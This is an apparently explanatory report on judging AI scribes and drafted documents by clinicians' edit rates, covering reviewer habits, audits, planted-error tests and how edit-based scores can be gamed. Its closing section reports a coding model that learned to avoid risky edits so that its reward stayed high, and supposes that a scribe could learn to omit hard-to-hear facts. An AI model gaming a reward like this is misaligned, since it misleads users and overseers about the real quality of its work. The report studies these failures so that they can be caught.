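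The tests also don't show how many edits the tagger missed, because they cover only those it found. GPT-5.5 labelled edits that it had simulated itself, and these may be easier for it to interpret than a hurried doctor's. The researchers repeated some of the work with Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter, and their main findings largely held. They also warn that the test records lack some of the notes the original clinicians had, so an edit can look ungrounded only because the supporting note is missing.

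The model's descriptions of edits can improve the other methods. When Jeong and colleagues grouped real edits to build their taxonomy, they found that embeddings of these descriptions isolated changes of meaning better than embeddings of the notes did. An embedding of "corrects the metformin dose" represents only the edit, while an embedding of the whole note also represents its other 279 words.

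If the tagger has a transcript that says 850 mg, it should label A's, B's and D's edits to the metformin line the same way a human coder would. For C it would return an empty list, as it would for a draft that needed no edits.

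## How reviewers' habits affect edit rates

Physicians' edit rates varied widely in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Differences in specialty, patients and draft quality probably explain part of that range, and personal taste explains another part. A hospital that judges its software by edit rates has to separate these influences, or its figures will change whenever different people start using the software.

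### Light and heavy editors at Irvine

Cho and colleagues used a dictionary method to count everyday and clinical terms in drafts and final notes. For each of the 207 clinicians with more than 10 note sections, they calculated the average change in the number of everyday terms per section and the share of sections with no change. They then used a clustering program to sort clinicians with similar figures into three groups.

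| Group | Clinicians | Average change in everyday terms per section | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 (84.5%) | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity editors | 28 (13.5%) | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 (1.9%) | About 0 | 100% |

The researchers set the number of groups to three, and the program would have returned three for almost any data. The result shows that clinicians vary widely, but not that they fall into three natural types.

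The high-intensity group's results are also hard to interpret. Its members removed an average of 133 everyday terms per section, but the average draft section contained only about 54. Their drafts must have been far longer than average, perhaps because their visits were longer or more complicated. The researchers didn't divide the count by draft length, so some of these clinicians may have cut an ordinary share of a very long text. The minimal editors may have edited more than the table shows, since the dictionary doesn't detect changed numbers.

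Clinicians differed most in how they edited the history of the present illness, which tells the patient's story in prose. The interquartile range of clinicians' typical changes was 35.6 everyday terms for that section, 13.5 for the assessment and plan, 7.0 for test results and 3.8 for the physical examination. Longer sections leave more to cut, and clinicians who cut the most terms didn't always cut the largest share. Clinicians deleted 43.5% of everyday terms from histories and 73.1% from results. A doctor who uses the scribe mainly for histories will therefore have a higher edit count than one who uses it mainly for results, even if their editing habits are the same.

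Cho and colleagues conclude that individual style matters more than specialty, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their significant result for variation between clinicians (P < .001) comes from a test that uses each clinician's typical change to compare the four note sections with each other. For specialty, the median change was −13 terms in surgery, −10 in primary care and −7 in other medical specialties (P = .083), which neither establishes a difference nor rules one out.

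Broad groups can hide differences within them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* found little difference between primary care and specialists in whether edits added or removed certainty, but individual specialties differed significantly, as did the two vendors. The study calls for case-mix adjustment, or accounting for differences in the patients each clinician sees.

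### Why clinicians make these edits

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians, whose answers help to distinguish edits made out of habit from edits the draft needed. The examples below come from those interviews. The researchers didn't make the rough classification in the last column.

| Reason | Example | Habit or requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Deleting talk about another patient's chemotherapy order | Requirement |
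| Specialty norms | Adding whether a rheumatology patient's disease activity is low, moderate or high | Mostly requirement |
| Billing | Listing every detail of a consent discussion in oncology | Requirement |
| Record layout | Pasting each plan under its own diagnosis | Requirement of the software |
| Legal exposure | Changing "due to" diabetes to "likely due to" | Some of each |
| Professional tone | Changing "black stool" to "melena" | Mostly habit |

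Some legal edits restore real doubt, while others only protect the doctor. Tone edits partly follow a shared convention, since doctors learn in training that a note shouldn't read like a transcript. Doctors' preferences about how terse a note should be are more personal. One clinician complained that the drafts were "too wordy and paragraphy".

Specialists can have high edit rates because the software doesn't write for their field. Of the 30 clinicians, 25 mentioned making notes more precise or complete for their specialty. One said a draft "sounded like an internal medicine doctor", and a psychiatrist found the assessments and plans "severely lacking" in nuance.

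Some requirements are also specific to a hospital. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Indian eye surgeons, one of the main kinds of edit was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. A surgeon who moved to another hospital might have to edit the same draft differently.

Clinicians' habits can also change the draft itself. Several clinicians at Irvine had learned to say aloud what the microphone could not pick up, for example that a rash was on the right arm when the patient only pointed. Others summarised the plan aloud at the end of the visit. These clinicians may edit less because they have given the scribe better information, so a low edit rate can reflect how someone talks as well as how they review.

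Guo and colleagues say that many edits reflect personal preferences, but they don't estimate how many. They recruited mainly from clinicians with more than 50 AI-assisted visits, so anyone who gave up on the scribe because it needed too much editing was unlikely to take part. Labelling edits one at a time would not give a reliable estimate. The experts who labelled edits for Jeong and colleagues often disagreed about which were personal, and some changes of clinical content, such as condensing a plan, can also be a matter of personal style. It is more practical to estimate how much each reviewer tends to edit by looking at many of their documents.

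### A model of reviewers and documents

A multilevel model is a statistical model for data in groups, such as many documents from each of many reviewers. A simple one treats each edit rate as a sum:

edit rate = average + reviewer effect + document effect + noise

The reviewer effect is how far a person's usual edit rate is above or below the average. The document effect is how much more or less editing a particular draft gets, whoever reviews it. Noise covers everything else, such as an interruption or a busy afternoon. If the average is 15%, a heavy editor (+10 points) who reviews an unusually good draft (−4) and is slightly fussier than usual that day (+1) will change 22% of it.

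The model measures the spread of each effect by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The share of variance due to reviewers is:

reviewer variance ÷ (reviewer variance + document variance + noise variance)

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for reviewers, 10 for documents and 5 for noise. The variances are 100, 100 and 25, so reviewers account for 100 ÷ 225, or 44%, of the total variance. In this invented hospital, knowing who reviewed a draft would help you predict its edit rate as much as knowing which draft it was.

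The calculation needs several documents per reviewer. If a doctor reviews one note and changes 35% of it, that doctor may be a heavy editor or may have had a bad draft. With 25 notes each, an analyst can compare the variation within each reviewer's notes with the variation between reviewers' averages. In the example, the variance within a reviewer's notes is 125, which comes from differences between documents plus noise. The variance between reviewers' averages is 105, which includes 5 from the variation within each reviewer's notes (125 ÷ 25). Subtracting 5 leaves the reviewer variance of 100.

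More notes also give a better estimate for each person. With these numbers, a reviewer's average is typically off by about 11 points after one note, 3.5 after 10 and 0.4 after 809. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot had between 10 and 809 notes each. A multilevel model allows for this by pulling the estimates for people with few notes towards the overall average. The model is still a simplification, because edit rates can't go below zero and are often at or near it, so real data may need a version designed for percentages.

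Specialty has to be a separate term in the model, because otherwise the reviewer effect for a rheumatologist includes every edit that rheumatology requires. Suppose 60 of the 100 units of reviewer variance come from differences between specialties and 40 from differences between colleagues in the same specialty. The share of the total variance that could reflect personal habit is then 40 ÷ 225, or 18%, instead of 100 ÷ 225, or 44%.

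Separating reviewers' habits from the needs of their specialties requires several reviewers in each specialty. The UC Davis pilot had only one dermatologist, one endocrinologist and one obstetrician-gynecologist, so this wasn't possible for those fields. Even the 18% would include other stable differences between doctors, such as seeing mostly new patients or narrating examinations aloud. Cho and colleagues don't report a share of variance for clinicians or specialties, so the size of the personal component at Irvine is unknown.

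### A rising edit rate with identical drafts

Suppose ten light editors, who each change 5% of the words in a draft, pilot an AI scribe at a hospital. The next month, ten heavy editors join, who each change 35%. If everyone reviews the same number of notes, the hospital's average edit rate rises from 5% to 20%, although the drafts are as good as before.

| | Light editors | Heavy editors | Hospital average |
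|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 5% | None yet | 5% |
| Month 2, same drafts | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Month 2, drafts that need a fifth less editing | 4% | 28% | 16% |

In the last row, the average has more than tripled even though a software update has cut everyone's editing by a fifth. Conversely, if the heavy editors get tired of correcting drafts and stop using the scribe, the average will fall back to 5%, and the vendor could present this as an improvement.

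The average also depends on how much each person uses the software. If the heavy editors each reviewed twice as many notes as the light editors, the average in the middle row would be 25%. Averaging per reviewer instead of per note avoids this, but it gives a lot of weight to people with few notes.

Something similar may have happened with the time doctors took to finish notes at Inova's emergency departments. In the early pilot, two or three clinicians completed their AI-assisted notes 19.1 hours after deciding whether to admit or discharge the patient, while their colleagues took 27.7 hours. After 166 clinicians had begun using the scribe, AI-assisted notes took 21.3 hours on average and conventional ones took 24.9, so the scribe's apparent advantage had shrunk from 8.6 hours to 3.6.

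Kashiouris and colleagues attribute this to the first users' advantage wearing off as others joined. That is plausible, because volunteers for a pilot may already be quick with their notes. But the early group wrote only about 205 AI-assisted notes, and the change in the gap was not statistically significant (P = .337), so chance could also explain it.

### Holding the reviewer constant

The easiest remedy is for a hospital to calculate how much each reviewer's edit rate changed between two periods and then average the changes, leaving out anyone who was present for only one period. In the example with identical drafts, the light editors' rate stayed at 5%, so the estimated change is zero. At Inova, an apparent saving in editing time disappeared when reviewers were compared in this way.

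Comparing the same reviewers' edit rates over time works only if their habits and documents stay much the same. During the Inova study, the typical user chose the AI scribe for only 16% of notes. About a year after the rollout, 77% of active users used it for more than 40% of their notes. A doctor who starts with simple visits and later adds complicated ones may edit more even if the software hasn't changed. Reviewers can also become quicker, more trusting or more tired. The comparison also leaves out newcomers, who may struggle most with the drafts.

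Random assignment keeps the choice of documents from biasing a comparison. A hospital comparing two versions of its software can randomly choose which version drafts each note, so that light and heavy editors, and easy and hard visits, are spread evenly across both. In the NYU comparison, Small and colleagues went further by having the same resident edit both the AI text and the physicians' text for each patient, in random order, so stricter residents can't account for the difference in editing. A resident could still remember a detail from one text while editing the other. Random order balances this effect between the two kinds of text but doesn't remove it.

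Hospitals can assign reviewers at random in some settings, such as a shared inbox where any of several nurses could answer a message. With an AI scribe's note, the clinician who saw the patient has to review it. Hospitals can still assign software versions at random to compare them fairly, but this doesn't separate the effect of a doctor's editing habits from the effect of that doctor's mix of patients.

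The most direct way to separate a reviewer's habits from the quality of a draft is to give the same draft to several reviewers. If nine out of ten change 500 mg to 850 mg, the dose was probably wrong, whereas a change from "twice daily" to "BID" that only one of them makes is probably a habit. When several reviewers edit each of several drafts, a statistical model can also estimate each draft's effect on the edit rate separately from noise, which is impossible when each draft has only one reviewer.

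Studies in which several doctors review the same note are usually small because the cost rises in proportion to the number of reviews. Reviewers who weren't at the visit can't correct the note from memory, and they may edit differently when no patient's care depends on the result. Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that a note is accurate, because doctors with similar training can all miss the same omission.

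### Dartmouth's estimate of a 26% saving

If clinicians edit towards their own preferences, drafts from software that has learned those preferences should need less editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a university announcement from July 2026, reports that adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate can reduce editing by 26%. The study behind it, by Seegmiller and colleagues, supports a narrower claim, because no clinician edited a draft and the researchers didn't adapt a model to any particular physician.

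They estimated editing by comparing each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A language model took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for matching content in the draft. Sentences with a match (M) could stay. Sentences without one would have to be added (A), and leftover sentences in the draft would have to be deleted (D). The score is:

edit-F1 = 2M ÷ (2M + A + D)

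Suppose that a draft has 10 sentences, the clinician's reply has 6, and 2 match. Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply from scratch would take 16 steps (10 deletions and 6 additions). Keeping the matches takes 12 (8 deletions and 4 additions), which saves 4 steps, so the score is 4 ÷ 16, or 25%. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 25% reduction in editing, but a clinician with a blank page would only have to write the 6 sentences. The score therefore doesn't show that using the draft is quicker than ignoring it, and Dartmouth says that the time doctors spend editing is a subject for future work.

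The 26% is the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its instructions described eight themes that clinicians' replies often contain, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans in case the patient gets worse. Without the themes, it scored 23%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower with the themes (22%) than without them (25%).

Training helped smaller models more. The researchers trained three of them on past replies, then on pairs of replies that differed in how well they covered the themes. The average score rose from 16% to 20% on the partly synthetic messages and from 10% to 14% on real ones. The comparison may favour these models because the clinicians wrote their replies in a form with a separate box for each theme. But the average also rose from 10% to 14% with replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients.

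Almost all of this gain reflects content. The matching model ignores differences in wording as long as the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite the sentence to keep its meaning. For example, "I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms" matches "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous." A model that learned only a doctor's tone would therefore gain little. After training, the share of the models' replies with questions about symptoms rose from 2% to 29%, close to the clinicians' 36%, and the share with treatment plans fell from 82% to 31%, compared with 19% for clinicians.

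What clinicians include in a reply is partly a personal habit. Three clinicians replied to the same 40 patient messages, and the researchers scored each clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another. The average score was 24%, about the same as for the best models. Some clinicians thought that telling patients what to do if they got worse was more of a burden than a help. When a patient wrote that allergy medicines weren't working, one clinician asked which ones the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked six questions, told the patient to book an appointment and explained when to call a nurse. Each would have to heavily edit a draft that matched the other's reply, even if it contained no errors.

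## Why a low edit rate does not show that drafts are accurate

Some reviewers rewrite drafts that contain no errors, and others sign drafts that contain several. An edit rate mixes these behaviours with the quality of the drafts, so it helps to give each quantity its own symbol:

- e is the share of AI drafts that contain an error.
- d is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects.
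- s is the chance that the reviewer makes a stylistic edit.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no draft has more than one error and that reviewers never add new ones. Then:

corrected documents = e × d

documents with a retained error = e × (1 − d)

unedited share = (1 − s) × (1 − e × d)

The last formula assumes that the two kinds of edit are independent. But reviewers who read closely probably make more of both, which would make the unedited share somewhat higher than the formula gives.

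### Two clinics with the same edit rate

In an invented example, the Hillcrest clinic has good drafts and careful doctors. The Brookside clinic's drafts contain errors three times as often, and its doctors miss most of them.

| | Hillcrest | Brookside |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error (e) | 5% | 15% |
| Detection rate (d) | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a stylistic edit (s) | 80% | 80% |
| Documents corrected | 4.5% | 4.5% |
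| Unedited share | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Documents with a retained error | 0.5% | 10.5% |

For every 1,000 documents, each clinic corrects 45 and leaves 191 untouched. Hillcrest signs 5 documents that contain an error and Brookside signs 105.

Classifying the edits better wouldn't help. A panel of experts that labelled every edit correctly would still find 45 substantive corrections at each clinic. The correction rate gives only the product of e and d. A rate of 4.5% also fits a clinic where 45% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch a tenth of the errors, which leaves an error in 40.5% of documents. The panel could conclude only that at least 4.5% of the drafts contained an error.

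The unedited share is even less informative because it depends mostly on style. Brookside's doctors would leave 20% of drafts unedited if they caught no errors and 17% if they caught every error. A small change in taste that lowered s from 80% to 75% would have a larger effect, raising the unedited share from 19.1% to 23.9%.

Under these assumptions, 84 of Brookside's 105 retained errors are in documents whose wording a doctor changed. Real doctors who skim may also edit less, so unedited drafts could contain somewhat more errors than average, but a hospital that checked only those drafts would still miss many of the errors.

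### Checking final versions against the source

The most direct remedy is to draw a random sample of final versions, edited and unedited, and compare each one with the recording, chart or case file. This estimates the share of documents with a retained error, which edit data can't provide. Adding the correction rate to this share gives e. At Brookside, e is 10.5% + 4.5% = 15%, and the detection rate is 4.5 ÷ 15, or 30%.

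Auditing 200 final versions from each clinic is enough to show that their error rates differ. An auditor would typically find 21 errors at Brookside and 1 at Hillcrest. Those counts are compatible with true error rates of about 7% to 16% at Brookside and 0.1% to 3% at Hillcrest.

Proving that an error rate is very low takes more work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, applies a standard rule to audits of AI drafts. The rule works equally well for final versions. If k audited documents contain no errors, the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3 ÷ k, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1% this way, a clinic needs 299 clean documents in a row. Hillcrest, with a true rate of 0.5%, would have a 22% chance of passing that test.

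The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues showed that the result also depends on how strict the standard is. Auditors should therefore apply one written standard to every document, without knowing which clinic or period it comes from.

Auditors miss errors too. In *RadMatch* (2026), a project on evaluating radiology reports, four radiologists looked for errors that researchers had inserted. On average, they logged 1.3 errors in reports with one or two inserted, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. They logged almost none in reports with no inserted errors, so they were more likely to undercount than to raise false alarms.

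Omissions are the hardest part of an audit. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up a citation in a draft, but nothing in the draft shows that a controlling case is missing. The lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. An auditor therefore has to check each statement in the document against the source and each important fact in the source against the document.

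Fact-checking software won't necessarily catch missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes that matched their transcripts, made copies with a single error, and asked AI judges to score both versions. Across eight designs, the judges' success rate in scoring the faulty copy lower was 79% to 94% when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed (guessing would give 50%). The results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. However, the more sensitive of two such methods still missed most omissions, flagging 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the clean ones.

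Some errors left in a signed note are discovered only later, in a referral, a medication list or another AI summary. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that studies should follow errors from the visit through the signed note to these later uses, and record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. This would provide information about harm that an audit at signing can't, but it couldn't replace the audit because it would miss errors that every later reader accepts.

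### Planting known errors

Researchers also measure the detection rate directly by putting known errors into AI drafts, asking people to review the drafts as they normally would, and counting how many of those errors remain. If Brookside's doctors corrected 30% of the planted errors, the hospital could divide its 4.5% correction rate by 0.30 and estimate that 15% of its real drafts contain an error.

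Few results of this kind exist for people reviewing AI drafts. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They did about equally well on omissions and factual errors. This is much closer to Brookside than to Hillcrest. At a detection rate of 30%, reviewers leave more than two errors in place for each one they correct.

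One experiment on patient messages can't establish how often reviewers catch errors in general. Doctors reviewing a note about a visit they have just conducted might do better, because they can compare it with their own memory. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg wrote in *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) that no study had measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in the AI-written notes they sign. They propose testing this with simulated visits, followed by drafts containing planted errors that get progressively harder to spot. Trainees would also rate how thoroughly they thought they had checked, then compare that rating with the number of errors they caught.

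Williams describes the same gap in law. Studies have measured how often particular legal tools make mistakes, and commercial research products gave incorrect or unsupported answers in 17% to 33% of cases. The studies have not measured how likely anyone is to catch those mistakes, yet New York's rules treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

Tests that plant errors in drafts can easily overstate how often reviewers catch mistakes. Participants know they are being watched, and if every third draft contains an error, they soon learn to expect one. Mixing a few faulty drafts into a long series of sound ones is more realistic but takes more of the reviewers' time. The test must also be kept out of live records, because a planted dosing error that a doctor missed could harm a patient.

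The inserted errors also have to matter. *RadMatch* inserted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, but when radiologists logged an invented finding, they graded it insignificant 71% of the time. A reviewer who leaves such an error in the text may have noticed it and decided it was harmless. Clinicians who aren't taking the test should therefore grade the errors' significance beforehand.

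### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals there are when they can't see them all, can also estimate how many errors two reviewers missed. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are already marked.

Suppose that clinicians correct 30 errors in a batch of AI drafts. An auditor reads the same drafts against the recordings, without seeing the clinicians' edits, and finds 40 errors. The two lists have 24 errors in common. The estimated total is:

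30 × 40 ÷ 24 = 50

The auditor found 24 of the clinicians' 30 errors, or 80%. If the auditor also found 80% of all the errors, the 40 errors the auditor found imply a total of 50. The clinicians and the auditor found 46 different errors between them, so both missed about 4. The clinicians found 30 of the estimated 50 errors, or 60%, which leaves about 20 in the signed documents. With counts this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 46 to about 55.

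The calculation assumes that the two reviewers search independently and that, for each reviewer, every error is equally easy to find. If some errors are hard for both reviewers to find, the estimate is too low, because they mostly find the same easy errors. For example, suppose a batch contains 40 wrong statements, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 60 omissions, each of which either has a 20% chance of finding. Each reviewer would find about 48 errors, with about 35 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 66 instead of 100.

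An experiment on AI reviewers suggests how much reviewers' misses can overlap. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. People reviewing clinical notes may miss omissions and other errors at more similar rates, as they did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues.

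Estimating omissions and wrong statements separately reduces this bias. In the example with 100 errors, it would give the right total on average. But the reviewers would find only two or three of the same omissions, so the estimate for omissions would be very uncertain.

Other problems push the estimate up. If one reviewer concentrates on medication and the other on the patient's history, their lists will overlap little and the formula will overestimate how many errors remain undetected. False alarms have the same effect, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. Someone has to check every reported error against the source before doing the calculation.

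### Studies that kept the source, draft and final version

For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers in Melbourne collected the transcript, AI draft and final note for 248 visits in June and July 2025. They could have used these texts to report the errors before and after review, but they didn't count the errors in either the drafts or the final notes. The study therefore can't show what share of the draft errors reviewers caught.

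Doctors made 722 additions (2.9 per visit) whose content was already in the transcript, which gives a rough count of the omissions they restored. These made up 95% of additions to the doctor's impression of the case, but only 77% of additions to the management plan. Not every such addition repaired a harmful omission, and nobody looked for important facts that were missing from both the draft and the final note. The doctors also made 271 deletions, but the study doesn't report how many removed something false.

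The researchers were mainly interested in time. They calculated how long doctors would need to read every word of the drafts at 238 words a minute, but didn't observe whether anyone did. Their estimate of 4.9 to 7.1 hours saved therefore assumes a full reading, which an audit would need to test. Someone could still use the stored texts to test the drafts' accuracy by listing the important facts in each transcript and checking them against both versions of the note.

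*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closer to counting errors before and after editing. At a hospital in Seoul, six physicians each edited AI drafts for the same 50 emergency cases in a simulated EHR. Five of the six (83%) removed a splint and dressing that the AI had invented, but with only six physicians, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The paper does not report how many of the drafts' six omissions the physicians restored.

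Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

| Mean rating | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. The drop in correctness was small, and the raters agreed less on correctness than on anything else. When the researchers used only each rater's first look at a case, the difference was no longer significant. So the study is weak evidence that editing did harm, but it gives no sign that editing made the notes more accurate overall. In the NYU comparison, Small and colleagues found that residents changed less of the AI texts but left slightly more invented content in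 them.

Results for speech recognition, an older technology, are more encouraging. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes that would mean review removed about 88% of them. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, which helps a reader notice it. Raka and colleagues argue that fluent AI notes encourage reviewers to accept them quickly, so reviewers may do worse with drafts from a language model. No study has compared the two kinds of draft with the same reviewers.

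### Whether better models explain a falling edit rate

A vendor might reply that edit rates are falling because the models are improving. This will often be true, since drafts with fewer errors need fewer corrections. But suppose that Brookside's correction rate falls from 4.5% to 1.5%:

| | Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Documents corrected | Retained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
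| After, if the drafts improved | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| After, if doctors checked less | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 13.5% |

Both changes can also happen together, because better drafts give reviewers a reason to check less. Lijo analyses a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of a missed error. Such a reviewer stops checking when the chance that an error remains falls to a threshold:

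threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs someone 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer lets through errors in 0.85% of documents whether the drafts are wrong 20% of the time or 1% of the time:

| Drafts with an error | Detection rate | Documents corrected | Retained errors |
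|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 19.2% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 83% | 4.2% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.15% | 0.85% |

The correction rate falls by more than 99%, but the final documents become no more accurate until the drafts' error rate drops below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking altogether. The exact result depends on the assumptions, including that the reviewer knows the true error rate and takes into account all the harm a missed error does, even if it falls on a patient or colleague. A reviewer who thinks the drafts are ten times better than they are will let through up to ten times as many errors.

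Lijo tested how a drafting model's stated error rate affects review, using an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when told the true rate. The experiment used one AI model, so it provides little evidence of how much less people would check.

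Some evidence suggests that clinicians behave similarly. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI, reports that they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. They checked more if they had seen errors before and less if they trusted the tools more. If better models make errors rarer, fewer clinicians will have recently seen one. The survey can't show whether clinicians were skipping passages they had good reason to trust or had become complacent.

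To support a claim that editing fell because drafts improved, a hospital could run the old and new software on the same stored consultations and have auditors check both sets of drafts to one standard. This measures the drafts' error rate without involving the reviewers. Fox and colleagues compared competing scribes this way. The hospital would also need to show that fewer errors remained in a sample of final versions, or that reviewers still caught as many planted errors as before. Passing the reading-time test would make it less likely that doctors were signing notes unread.

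### When a low edit rate is an alarm

An edit rate is much more useful once an audit has measured what share of the drafts contain errors. Correcting an error requires an edit, so if the share of documents that reviewers edit is smaller than the share with errors, the difference is the minimum share of final versions that still contain an error.

In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure before any clinician had reviewed them. If a hospital's clinicians edited only 20% of drafts of that quality, at least 11.3% of the signed notes would contain a failure, even if every edit was a perfect correction. These two rates would be enough to show that review was failing, without reading any of the edits.

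A high edit rate doesn't show that reviewers corrected the errors in the drafts, either. Physicians edited 85% of notes in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, but based on that figure alone, they could have corrected every error or none.

Comparing colleagues can also reveal a possible problem before any audit. If one doctor's share of edited notes drops from 60% to 5% while colleagues in the same specialty, with the same software and similar patients, edit as much as before, the drop is probably not due to better drafts. The doctor may have changed templates or stopped polishing the wording, so the hospital should check some of that doctor's signed notes against their sources before drawing a conclusion.

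A sudden rise in corrections is just as urgent. If corrections at Brookside doubled in the week after a software update and its doctors were checking no more carefully than before, the share of documents with uncorrected errors would have doubled too, from 10.5% to 21%.

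## Edit rates as product targets and training signals

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Edit rates are vulnerable to this because a vendor, a reviewer or an AI model can lower them without making any document more accurate.

### What vendors can change

Some companies already include editing in their quality scores. *DeepScore* (Oleson, 2024) describes how the scribe company DeepScribe averages six percentages into one score. One of the six is the share of notes in which the clinician substituted fewer than 10% of the words. That share was 95.0% for about 135,900 notes from the first half of 2024.

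The calculation ignores added and deleted words because clinicians often add facts that nobody mentioned during the visit and delete relevant ones as a matter of taste. This is sensible, but it means a note can count as barely edited even when the doctor has added a missing allergy and deleted an invented diagnosis.

Averaging also lets a gain in one component offset a loss in another. In a test on 100 notes, the drafts captured 90.2% of the important facts. If DeepScribe raised its share of lightly edited notes from 95% to 100%, the capture rate could fall to 85.2% without changing the overall score. Nothing suggests that the company has done this. Four of the other five components come from comparing drafts with notes by human experts. Oleson also acknowledges that heavy editing may reflect preference instead of error.

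The easiest way to reduce editing is for the software to write the way the clinician does, which leaves the clinician less to retype. According to Healthcare IT News' *Customizing AI scribes is key to reducing clinician editing time*, DeepScribe offers more than 50 customisation settings for this purpose. But if the software learned Reviewer B's shorthand, B's edits to the metformin line would fall from 8 words to none even though the dose would still be wrong.

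Companies disagree with some outside evaluators about how much clinicians' approval should count. Researchers at Suki, another scribe company, argue that measures of note quality should reflect physician acceptance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* warns against using a related measure, clinicians' preference for AI summaries, as a proxy for correctness or safety.

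Vaguer wording might also reduce edits. "Continue metformin at the current dose" contains no number to correct, though it is less useful to the next doctor. But vague wording could also lead to more edits, since clinicians at Irvine often replaced vague phrases with exact ones. A vendor could also reduce edits by making editing harder, for example by putting the sign button on the first screen and the text editor two clicks away.

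When a vendor scores a new model by its edit distance from stored final versions, a correct draft can score worse than a wrong one. *Edit distance* (Schelfhout, 2022) gives an example from machine translation in which the stored translation is "The cat bit the dog." The mistranslation "The cat hit the dog" is 1 character away, while "The dog was bitten by the cat" is 16 away, although it needs no correction. Stored clinical notes are also biased toward the old model, because clinicians produced them by editing its drafts. A new model can therefore score well by repeating the old model's wording, including any errors the clinicians missed.

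### What reviewers can change

Some translation companies pay the people who correct machine translations by edit distance. GALA, an association of translation companies, warns in its *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models* that this gives these editors a reason to make more edits, when the goal is to leave good text alone. Schelfhout points out that a specialist may have to check every technical term in a sentence and find them all correct. The edit distance is then zero, so this payment method counts the checking as no work. Neither source measures how translators respond to these incentives.

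Hospitals could create similar incentives. If a hospital questions doctors who never edit, Reviewer C can change "two weeks" to "2 weeks" and avoid being questioned. If it treats heavy editing as inefficient, a doctor may leave a doubtful statement in place.

Police officers can make token edits to Draft One's reports too. They have to deal with every placeholder before submitting a report, but according to Police Magazine they can remove one instead of filling it in. Removing it counts as an edit, although the report still lacks the information.

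### A coding model that avoided edits

The clearest observed case of a model exploiting an edit-based score comes from programming. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor trains its model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. The company can release an updated model every five hours.

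Part of the reward depended on the changes Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but the engineers noticed the trend and changed the reward. In a live comparison, the training made Composer's changes 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

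The comparison with AI scribes is imperfect because here the model edited code, whereas a reviewer edits a scribe's draft. A scribe rewarded for avoiding corrections could learn to leave out a dose that was hard to hear, but this would improve its score only if reviewers often missed the omission.

The evidence for the various effects is uneven:

| Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model avoids risky edits to protect its reward | Observed in a live coding product |
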